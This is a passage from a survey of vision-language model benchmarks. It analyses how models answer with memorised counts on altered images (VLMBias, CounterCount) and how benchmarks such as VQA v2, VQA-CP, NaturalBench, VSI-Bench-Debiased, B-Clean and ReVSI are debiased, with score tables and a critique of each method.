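A model must have learned a fact before that fact can mislead it, so Vo and colleagues first tested five models on 66 unaltered pictures. The models, all from the first half of 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They identified every subject and gave every number correctly. This confirms that the models had learned about the subjects, but it doesn't show that they can count, because a model answering from memory would also score 100%.

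On the altered pictures, models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched the expected but wrong answer (the bias rate).

| Domain | What differs from usual | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Logos | The number of stripes, rings, points or similar parts | 6.1% | 93.0% |
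| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Optical illusions | In half of them, the textbook answer is wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |

About 91% of the wrong answers were the one common knowledge would suggest, whereas random miscounting would have spread the errors over several numbers. The models answered correctly for 2.5% of the five-legged mammals and 1.0% of the three-legged birds. None of them gave a correct answer on Sudoku and Go boards with a line too many or too few. The three models that reason before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) did much better than the other two only on chess pieces, where they got 27% to 44% right, compared with 9% for the others.

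The optical illusions don't belong in the average. Their questions are yes/no, so guessing gives 50%, and half of the pictures show the ordinary illusion, for which the textbook answer is correct. The models scored 78.0% on the ordinary illusions and 23.7% on the altered ones. The 49.1% bias rate for the illusions must include every wrong answer, even on the ordinary ones, because it and the accuracy add up to almost exactly 100%. Without the illusions, average accuracy falls to 11.4% and the average bias rate rises to 80.2%.

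Vo and colleagues also asked a yes/no question about each picture, such as whether a five-legged puma is "an animal with 4 legs". Accuracy was 100% on the originals and 25.1% on the altered pictures. They take this as confirmation of the bias, but the correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture, so a model that tends to say "yes" would produce the same pattern. Another test has the same problem. The models saw the normal and altered animals side by side and had to say whether both had the same number of legs. The right answer was always "no", and the models gave it only 11.8% of the time. The counting questions are better evidence, since a tendency to say "yes" can't make a model answer "four".

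### What triggers the usual answer

Vo and colleagues tested what prompts the usual answer by removing the background from the pictures and asking the counting questions again. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.1%, and the bias rate fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. All five models improved, by 12 to 26 points.

"Background" is a loose description of what they removed. They cropped the animals to show little more than the legs and redrew the flags so that they no longer looked much like the originals. These changes make the subject harder to recognise, but they can also make the parts being counted larger and easier to see. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the picture contributes to the error, but it doesn't separate the effect of the scenery from that of the animal's own body.

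Wrong answers other than the usual one rose from 7% to 27% of the total. The bias rate fell by about 41 points and accuracy rose by about 21, so only around half of the lost biased answers became correct ones. Apparently the models also couldn't count the parts reliably, even with less of the familiar subject in view, and many of their original answers had hidden this weakness.

#### Patterns within the picture

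Each cell in the patterned grids contains a few circles or tally marks, and the number increases steadily from the edge of the grid to the centre. One cell breaks the pattern, and the models are asked how many circles or marks it contains. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, which show no familiar subject, so no model could have learned their contents from the web. Yet 43.5% of the time, the models gave the number that the pattern predicted, and these answers made up 56% of their errors.

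Regularities in the image alone can thus lead a model to an expected answer. But some of these errors may occur because the model counts the marks in a neighbouring cell by mistake. Cells at the same distance from the edge normally contain the same number of marks, so this mistake would often produce the expected answer too.

#### Words in the picture and in the question

Written words can also act as a cue. Vo and colleagues added a strip naming the subject, such as "Adidas", to the top of each picture and left the rest unchanged. The name doesn't indicate how many stripes the pictured shoe has, but adding it lowered average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.6%. Accuracy fell by about 6.5 points for o3 and o4-mini and by less than three for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

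Putting the name in the question had a similar effect on the two models tested, lowering accuracy by 2.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.1 points for o4-mini. Most of o4-mini's loss came from chess pieces, where its accuracy fell from 44.1% to 15.6%. Neither model's accuracy fell on animals, but both had been right less than 1% of the time without the name.

This matters for earlier benchmarks, whose questions often named the subject or suggested an answer. HallusionBench, from 2024, asks yes/no questions about 181 hand-edited counterfactual images. Vo and colleagues object that such questions mention the thing the image contradicts, so a wrong answer could come from the wording. ViLP, from 2025, has one set of questions with a misleading fact and one without, but some questions in the second set still name a well-known subject, such as one that asks in which city Red Square is located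 "from the image". Others are ambiguous. One asks which animal stores fat in its humps and shows a horse with humps, though it is debatable whether such an animal is still a horse. Only 12 of ViLP's 300 questions involve counting.

The objection is sound, since a question meant to test whether a model uses an image should not hint at the wrong answer. But including the name in the question lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on average, while accuracy was more than 80 points lower on altered pictures than on ordinary ones. Loaded wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors on the older benchmarks, although a misleading fact could lower accuracy more than a name does.

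### CounterCount

VLMBias often asks for large numbers, such as the 31 pieces left on a chessboard, which makes it hard to tell a biased answer from a failure to count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by using small numbers. It has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, including parrots, cars, cottages and the Starbucks logo. An image generator drew each subject normally, then changed the number of one part and left the rest of the scene the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand and had the generator redo those that failed.

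The researchers tested 16 models with reasoning switched off. Fourteen were open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and the other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Each question had four options, including the usual number and the number shown in the image. For comparison, 25 people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

| | VLMBias, five models from 2025 | CounterCount, 16 models | CounterCount, people |
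|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 100% | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy on altered pictures | 17.05% | 49.5% | 97.5% |
| Bias rate | 75.7% | 39.1% | not given |
| Usual answer as a share of errors | 91% | 77% | not given |

The usual number made up 77% of the errors, far more than the one third expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. When the models completed a sentence instead of choosing an option, accuracy on the altered pictures was 46.8% and the bias rate was 39.3%, so the options themselves aren't the cause.

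Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B had the highest accuracy on altered pictures, 64.6%. Model size doesn't have a consistent effect, as with the contrastive models tested on UrbanCars. Within most of the open-weight families, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures and less biased, but Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two models had the higher bias rate in both families they compared, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL.

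#### Why the two benchmarks give different figures

The two papers have no models in common, so their results can't show how much of the difference between 17% and 49.5% comes from better models. Some of it clearly comes from the pictures. In VLMBias, an animal always has exactly one extra leg. CounterCount includes a giraffe with five heads and a T-shirt with four sleeves, which are much harder to overlook. The contrast is clearest for flags, where models scored 9.3% in VLMBias, with images such as an American flag with 14 stripes instead of 13, but 78% in CounterCount, with images such as a Japanese flag with two red circles.

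On CounterCount's altered pictures, accuracy also fell with larger counts, from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy showed no such decline on the ordinary pictures. Counting to eight should be about equally hard in both, so the models probably relied on knowing the usual number in the ordinary pictures, which hid their weak counting.

Models also miss a removed part more often than an added one. The bias rate was 64% to 67% when the picture had fewer parts than usual and 22% to 36% when it had more. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that models use prior knowledge to fill in what is missing. The wording of the question may also contribute when all the parts are gone, since asking how many tails a cat has implies it has at least one.

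#### Blurring and warnings

Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, to make the subjects harder to recognise. This raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points and lowered the bias rate by 4.8. The gain is much smaller than the 21 points from removing the background in VLMBias, but blurring is a milder change. The parts stay the same size, and a model can still recognise the animal from a sharp wing or leg.

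In another experiment, the models were warned that some images were digitally altered and told to count only what they saw. On average, the warning had the same effect as blurring, and accuracy reached 53.8%. People scored 97.5% without the warning and 97.8% with it. In VLMBias, a similar instruction not to assume anything from prior knowledge had raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the prior knowledge can't come from language alone. The result shows that the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer, but once a model has recognised a parrot, the number of legs it gives could still come from training text about parrots. Alzahrani and colleagues also examined the models' attention to the counted parts, which bears on whether the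 models miss the evidence or detect it without using it.

### Are the questions fair?

#### Ambiguous pictures

Image generators also have learned associations. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. A generator might similarly draw a fifth leg that looks like a shadow or a tail, and "four" would then be a reasonable answer. Vo and colleagues' human scores address this objection, because 78 people counted the animals' legs after a brief look at each picture.

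| Viewing time | Accuracy on altered animals | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| 1 second | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 seconds | 93.8% | 5.0% |

In a study that covered only animals, people given two seconds answered 75 of 80 questions correctly, so the extra legs are usually clear. The flags, boards and grids are less likely to be ambiguous because code drew them with an exact number of parts, and models did badly on those too. There is no human score for the logos, so there is some doubt about whether the small emblems on cars are clear.

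CounterCount's human score covers all of its categories, but two features of the study favour people. First, the score is based on a majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Individual participants were probably right more than 70% of the time, since they first had to pass a counting test. Second, six of the ten pictures in that test were altered, so people knew before they began that unusual numbers were likely, which may be why the warning didn't help them. In the VLMBias study, half of the pictures each person saw were altered, so people could also learn to expect alterations. The human scores show that the correct answer is visible, but they are a less reliable measure of how well an unprepared person would do.

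#### Details too small to see

Models were right about 17.6% of the altered logos on shoes but only 0.4% of those on cars, where the logos are usually smaller in the picture. This fits the idea that the image encoder loses fine details. If so, larger images should help, but tripling the width and height of the VLMBias images raised average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%. Enlarging a picture can't add details that it never contained, so this test doesn't fully settle whether lost detail explains the errors.

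Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to mark each object it counts, was correct on 74.4% of the altered animal pictures in VLMBias, where the five larger models averaged 2.1%. The animals' legs are evidently large enough for a VLM to find. Moondream-2B was correct on only 16.9% of the logos and none of the patterned grids, so small details may still explain some of the errors outside the animal pictures.

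#### Sensible use of expectations

Almost every dog has four legs. A viewer who seems to see five might do well to assume a mistake, just as a model with weak perception does best to follow the umbrella when it predicts the weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dog in 10,000 photographs has five legs, and that a model tells four legs from five correctly 99% of the time. If it seems to see five, the odds are

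$$\frac{P(\text{five}\mid\text{looks like five})}{P(\text{four}\mid\text{looks like five})} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx \frac{1}{101}$$

The model should therefore answer "four", even if its perception is 99% accurate. People also rely on expectations. When they had only 0.2 seconds to look, they gave the usual number in about a third of their answers about the altered animals, and this share shrank as they saw more.

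The argument explains why a model might default to the usual number, and it also predicts how the model should respond to a warning. If the model learns that one picture in ten is altered, the odds become 0.1 × 0.99 to 0.9 × 0.01, or 11 to 1 in favour of five legs, so it should nearly always trust what it sees. CounterCount's warning improved accuracy by only 4.3 points. Either the models' perception is much worse than 99% accurate, or they give the warning too little weight.

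The bias rate can't distinguish between these explanations. A model may answer "four" because it ignores a clearly visible fifth leg or because it can't make out the legs and falls back on the usual number. In one VLMBias experiment, Vo and colleagues showed two models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini's bias rate dropped from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. It mostly replaced the usual number with other wrong ones, so its original bias rate had not measured its ability to count.

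GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8% with the same help. This gain may not reflect successful counting, because 68 of the 91 altered animals have five legs, so copying "five" from the example would have given about 75%.

### Newer models

Scores on VLMBias have risen considerably since the first five models were tested. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, and it averaged 30.7%. Most of the improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, and it still answered correctly for only 4.8% of the animals. ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, reported much higher scores in a comparison it published with its Seed2.0 models in 2026.

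| Model | VLMBias score |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 80.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 42.8 |

ByteDance Seed may have run the test differently from Vo and colleagues, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than four times Gemini 2.5 Pro's original 16.0%, and different settings are unlikely to explain all of that. The failure is no longer universal, but GPT-5.4's score shows that at least one strong model still had it.

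A model can also score higher by learning patterns in the benchmark. Every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, so a model that always added one to the number it remembered would get them all right without looking at the legs. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports training two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on VLMBias's altered animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, but the gains in other domains were smaller and less consistent.

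The best models are now good at ordinary counting. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. The sample questions involve counting objects or people, such as the capsules left in a blister pack or the workers on a building site. These have no usual number that a model could give without counting, so the scores are good evidence that the models can count. The scores don't show whether the models would still count the legs in an image of a five-legged dog. But if one of them answered "four", a general inability to count would be a much less convincing explanation than it was for the models of 2025.

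## How is a benchmark debiased, and how far do scores fall?

A debiased benchmark is a test built or filtered so that known shortcuts don't yield the right answer. VLMBias and CounterCount needed a new picture for every question, but most benchmarks consist of thousands of ordinary questions about ordinary photographs, and researchers can debias these without editing any pictures. They can add a second image to each question, divide the training and test data differently, delete questions, write new ones or change how much each question counts.

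### Two images for every question

In the original VQA benchmark, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and a model that said "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on them. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, point out that evening out the answers across the whole benchmark wouldn't solve this. A model could still learn that "Is there a clock" goes with "yes" (98% of the time) and "Is the man standing" with "no" (69%), so the answer has to vary for each individual question.

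For VQA v2, a crowd worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original photograph and was asked to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting benchmark has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the new ones after training on the old data. A simpler model fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and a similar model without images fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. Images therefore added 6.2 points on both sets of questions, and the simpler model's entire fall matches the fall in the text-only score. Training both models on a balanced set of the same size as the old one widened the gap between them to 7.8 points.

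For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second image, sometimes because the answer it had to show was rare, such as a banana that wasn't yellow. Pairing therefore tends to leave out the questions where the language prior is strongest. In about 9% of cases, the ten workers gave the new photograph the same answer as the old one. The scoring is also flawed because a model that ignores the image can still get one half of each pair right.

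*NaturalBench* (2024) removes that credit. Its researchers searched for pairs of captioned photographs that both CLIP and BLIP-2, another early VLM, matched to the wrong captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the captions, and the researchers kept those where two annotators agreed on the answer. Each test item has two images and two questions, and changing either the image or the question changes the right answer. A model gets a point on the main measure, group accuracy, only if it answers all four image-question combinations correctly.

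A hypothetical item has two photographs of a person holding an umbrella, one in rain and one in sunshine, and two questions, "Is it raining?" and "Is the sun shining?"

| Rule | Single answers right | Questions right for both images | Images with both questions right | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "yes" | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Assume rain because of the umbrella | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
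| Read the light | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

A model that always gives the same answer gets half of the single answers right but never earns a group point, whereas random guessing earns one in 1/16 of cases (6.25%). The same is true of a model that gives each question a fixed answer without using the image, or one that relies on a visual cue present in both photographs. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned without images on half of NaturalBench, still didn't beat chance on the other half.

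| Model | Single answers | Group accuracy | Group accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |

The last column is the single-answer accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the group score expected if errors were independent. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it nearly equals the actual score, so most of the drop from 86% to 55% comes from requiring all four answers to be right. LLaVA-1.5 scores clearly lower than expected, as a model would if it often repeated an answer across the two images. The comparison is rough because some items are harder than others, which clusters errors and raises the group score. That increase could mask the effect of repeated answers in o3's score.

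To check for repetition more directly, the researchers took the probability that a model gave to each answer and shifted the cut-off for each item until two of the four combinations got one answer and two got the other. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4% to 49.7%. Chance accuracy also rises, to one in six, because there are only six ways to give each answer to two of the four combinations. Even so, the models often ranked the probabilities correctly but answered wrongly because of a general preference for "yes" or for option B. This correction can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which questions belong together.

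A weakness of NaturalBench is that it uses only pairs of photographs that CLIP had already confused. Many generative VLMs use a CLIP-type image encoder, so these pairs are unusually hard for them to tell apart. A low score therefore reflects both that difficulty and any effect of losing the shortcuts.

### Different answers in training and test

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) redistributed VQA's existing questions between the training and test data. They grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigned each whole group to one side. For example, "What color is the" questions answered "white" can go into training, and those answered "black" into the test. In the first version of the resulting benchmark, VQA-CP, "tennis" is the most common sport in training and "skiing" is the most common in the test.

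MCB scored 59.7% on VQA v2 and 36.3% on the version of VQA-CP made from the same questions. On VQA-CP's yes/no questions it scored 41.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model without images fell from 43.0% to 16.0%. MCB's drop is much larger than the six points it lost to pairing because balanced pairs make the prior useless, while VQA-CP makes it favor the wrong answer.

That also makes the benchmark easy to beat for anyone who knows how it works. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows that the answers to each type of question have roughly inverse frequencies in training and test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the training answers to some type are "no" and 10% are "yes". A program that picks answers in proportion to the inverse of these frequencies says "yes" nine times in ten. If 90% of the test answers are "yes", it is right

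$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of the time without looking at the image or at the rest of the question. The paper's simple baselines, one of which produces random answers, beat the best published methods on some question types.

Most of those methods relied on the inversion, deliberately or not. VQA-CP had no validation set, so researchers commonly tuned their models on the test set, which favours settings that happen to reverse the training answers. They then retrained on VQA v2 to check that ordinary performance hadn't suffered. Answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so the reversal had little effect there and the check didn't reveal it.

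One group of methods trained models to rely on the image regions people had marked as relevant. Two of these, HINT and SCR, had published scores of 46.7% and 49.5%, compared with 40.1% for the model they started from. But *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) found that scores also improved when random regions were used instead, even if those regions changed on every pass through the data. So the higher scores were not evidence that the models had learned where to look.

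*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) responded with several test sets, each with a different shift, and found that methods built for one shortcut didn't work across all of them. Another limit is that researchers have to train the model themselves, because they can't choose what a commercial VLM was trained on and so can't make its training answers differ from the test answers in a known way.

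### Removing questions that don't need the image

Filtering works with any model because it changes only the test. The MMBench question "Is the African Elephant the smallest or largest land animal?" can be answered without a picture, so a designer can find it with a blind test and delete it. MMStar's designers filtered their candidate questions this way. According to Brown and colleagues, MMMU-Pro's designers began by deleting the MMMU questions that text-only models got right.

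Patterns in the answers can survive such a filter. *NaturalBench* reports that in MMStar, "yes" is still the right answer three times as often as "no", and "sad" three times as often as "happy". A filter also becomes less effective as newer models come out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released after the benchmark, answers nearly half of MMMU-Pro's questions without the images.

#### Iterative Bias Pruning

Brown and colleagues designed Iterative Bias Pruning to catch learnable patterns too. It uses the scores from their Stress-Test, which rate how well a text-only model can answer each question after training on the others. In simplified form, the procedure is:

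```
input: questions D, removal budget B, batch size b, threshold t

removed = 0
while removed < B:
    score every question in D with the text-only probe
    if the highest score <= t: stop
    m = min(b, B - removed)
    delete the m questions with the highest scores from D
    removed = removed + m
return D
```

The repeated scoring matters because each deletion changes which answers are common. For example, a set of 100 counting questions might have 55 with the answer "2", 25 with "3" and 20 with "4". A probe that always guesses the most common answer would get 55% right. Deleting all 55 at once would make "3" the right answer to 56% of the rest, so the probe would do as well as before. If the designer instead deleted ten at a time and scored the questions again after each batch, only 25 questions with the answer "2" would remain after three batches, and the probe would get 36% right.

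For VSI-Bench, the probe was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Using features such as the average size of each kind of object in the other questions, it scored 61.4 on object sizes, compared with 29.9 for always giving the most common answer. Removing 54% of the questions by pruning within each question type widened a fine-tuned model's vision-blind gap from 12.4 points to between 14.1 and 14.7, while removing as many at random left it at 12.2 to 12.4. Pruning only 19.5% of the questions, without separating the types, left the gap unchanged. On MMMU, where there was little for the probe to learn, pruning also did no better than random removal.

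Which questions are removed depends heavily on the choice of probe. In one comparison, the language model selected 200 VSI-Bench questions and the random forest selected 1,000. The two sets shared 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from how the questions were scored, since the language model's ranking subtracted how well it could already answer them before training. But replacing Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B also changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

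#### VSI-Bench-Debiased

Brown and colleagues made their released debiased set with separate handwritten filters for each question type, rather than with this algorithm. The filters use only statistics of the answers. For object sizes, one statistic is how close the answer is to the average for that kind of object, so a question about a typical-sized dishwasher is more likely to be removed than one about an unusually large ceiling light. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

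| Model | With videos | Blind | Vision-blind gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 → 58.3 | 46.9 → 32.3 | 19.2 → 26.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1 → 48.7 | 44.7 → 32.0 | 12.4 → 16.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 → 41.5 | 32.5 → 28.2 | 11.1 → 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9 → 29.6 | 27.0 → 21.2 | 9.0 → 8.5 |

The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video, which had trained on VSI-Bench's templates, lost 12.7 points without the videos but only 8.4 with them, so the gap between its two scores widened. When Brown and colleagues instead removed 54% of the questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average, so the widening depends on which questions are removed. The effect was large only for this model and Cambrian-S, the two models with the highest initial scores without video. For LLaVA-OneVision, the gap narrowed slightly.

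Many text shortcuts probably remain, since the fine-tuned model still scores 32.0 without the videos, about two thirds of its score with them. Brown and colleagues didn't run the Stress-Test again on the filtered set. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Because of this change, Brown and colleagues offer the filtered set as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

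Developers of spatial models now use the debiased benchmark to check their gains, as in *SpatialDuet* (2026). *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its four-billion-parameter model fell from 62.7 to 56.4 and its eight-billion-parameter model from 63.3 to 57.0. It treats a fall of "only 6.3 points" as a sign of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video lost just 5.4 points before any fine-tuning, when it was much weaker, so a small fall is poor evidence of spatial skill. Blind scores for the two models would be more informative.

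#### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues filter a benchmark for a particular set of models. Their procedure, B-Clean, has four steps:

1. Every model answers the whole benchmark without the images and without a warning that they are missing.
2. The researchers delete each question that at least one of the models got right.
3. Optionally, they train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training data, and delete whatever else it can answer.
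4. Every model answers the remaining questions with the images.

They applied this procedure, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
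| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads on every version. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM after the cleaning, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text shortcuts had inflated the original rankings. The new order is weak evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro leads by only about five questions on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, and the two models were only eight questions apart, out of 2,000, on the original MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is a more solid change.

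MicroVQA's questions have up to five options, and the cleaned scores are close to the 20% that guessing among five would give. The filter causes part of the drop, because it keeps only questions that all three models answered wrongly without the image. Lucky guesses therefore remove some questions that do need the image. Adding a fourth model would shrink the set again and change every score, so Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as absolute or comparing them with those of models outside the group.

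### Writing the questions again

Filtering a benchmark cannot correct errors in its answer key. VSI-Bench takes its answers from existing 3D scans of rooms, and *ReVSI* (2026) finds that these scans leave out objects clearly visible in the videos and give some doors and windows impossible heights. Many models are also given only 16 to 64 frames of a video that has thousands. If a room has three chairs and one never appears in those frames, a model that correctly counts the two visible chairs is marked wrong.

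The researchers therefore relabelled the objects in 381 scenes by hand and wrote new questions, with separate answers for 16, 32 and 64 frames and for the full video. They also changed the mix of answers. VSI-Bench had excluded objects that appear only once, which helped make "2" such a common answer. ReVSI restores some of those objects and adds questions about the combined number of two kinds of object. It drops objects of nearly fixed size, such as toilets and beds, and distances under one metre.

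The averages below cover the seven task types that VSI-Bench and ReVSI share. Some of the VSI-Bench averages printed in the paper don't match the seven scores beside them, perhaps because they include an eighth task that ReVSI leaves out, so some averages below differ from the printed ones.

| Model | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.8 | 54.1 |
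| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| VLM3R-7B, fine-tuned for spatial tasks | 63.9 | 50.1 |
| Cambrian-S-7B, fine-tuned for spatial tasks | 65.7 | 49.1 |

The two fine-tuned models rank first on VSI-Bench and the two commercial ones last, but on ReVSI, Gemini 3 Pro leads and Cambrian-S comes last. Counting scores changed most, with Qwen3-VL-32B falling from 74.0 to 46.9 while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 45.3 to 60.1. Fine-tuning also looks less useful on ReVSI. VLM3R's gain over its base model shrinks from 27.5 points to 19.3, and SpaceR-7B, another fine-tuned model, scores lower than its base model.

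These changes don't all come from removing shortcuts, since the answer key, the frames and the difficulty changed at the same time. The scoring rule matters as well. Both benchmarks give numerical answers partial credit according to how many of ten thresholds they meet:

$$\mathrm{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right]$$

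Here y is the correct number and ŷ is the model's answer. An error of half a metre scores 0 when the true distance is one metre but 0.8 when it is five metres. ReVSI's distances are longer than VSI-Bench's, so most models score higher on its distance questions. On a counting question, answering "2" when there are three objects scores 0.4. Always giving the most common count scores 52.2 on ReVSI, down from 62.1 on VSI-Bench. That is still higher than every open model in the comparison, so the counting questions remain far from balanced.

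A separate test gives better evidence about shortcuts. The researchers cut every video frame that showed a particular object and asked the models to count that object, so the right answer was always zero. People were right every time, GPT-5.2 was right 74.0% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 50.5%, InternVL3.5-38B 9.1%, and the six fine-tuned models between 0% and 8.1%. With a completely black video, Qwen3-VL-32B always answered zero, while InternVL3.5 consistently answered "2", the most common count in VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned models may also have learned that zero is not a possible answer, because most of their training questions came from a process like VSI-Bench's, which never asks about an object that isn't there.

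ReVSI took a great deal of expert work, so the method is hard to repeat on a larger scale. Newer models are already scoring higher on the benchmark. In September 2026, *SpatialSpeak* reported an average of 62.8 for a model built on a four-billion-parameter VLM, 8.7 points above the best competing model in its comparison.

### Changing the weights

It takes less work to keep every question and change how much each one counts. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation*, also from 2026, does this for VSI-Bench with a score called FN-VSI. The researchers look for factors that affect scores but that the benchmark isn't meant to test, such as the source of the scene, the kind of object, the value of the right answer and simple visual properties of the video. Because these factors overlap, the researchers measure how much information each one gives about a model's score (the mutual information),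 first alone and then with the other factors taken into account. Several apparent effects disappear in the second measurement. The value of the right answer and the kind of object still have a strong influence, and FN-VSI weights the questions to cancel these two effects.

Suppose that 55% of counting questions have the answer "2" and the rest are spread over four other numbers. Model A gets 90% of the "2" questions right and 30% of the others, while model B gets 60% right throughout. With ordinary scoring, A leads by 63% to 60%. If each of the five answers counts equally, A scores

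$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 42\%$$

and B still scores 60%. FN-VSI likewise changes the order of real models substantially. But reweighting leaves wrong answer keys in place and can cancel only the factors that someone has measured. It also makes scores noisier if a few unusual questions have to carry much of the weight.

### Scores before and after

Each row of this table gives one model's score on the standard and debiased versions of a benchmark. The rows use different questions, scoring rules and chance levels, so the size of a fall doesn't show which method removes the most shortcuts.

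| Debiased benchmark | Method | Model | Date of test | Standard score | Debiased score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | Paired images | MCB | 2016 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Shifted answers | MCB | 2017 | 59.7 | 36.3 |
| NaturalBench | Paired images and questions | o3 | 2025 | 86.1 (single answers) | 55.1 (groups of four) |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | Hand-written filters | LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 2025 | 57.1 | 48.7 |
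| VSI-Bench-Debiased | Hand-written filters | Ouro-Spatial-8B | June 2026 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, B-Clean | Blind filter for three models | Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, B-Clean | Blind filter for three models | Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA, B-Clean | Blind filter for three models | Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| ReVSI | New labels and questions | Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | 57.2 | 60.9 |
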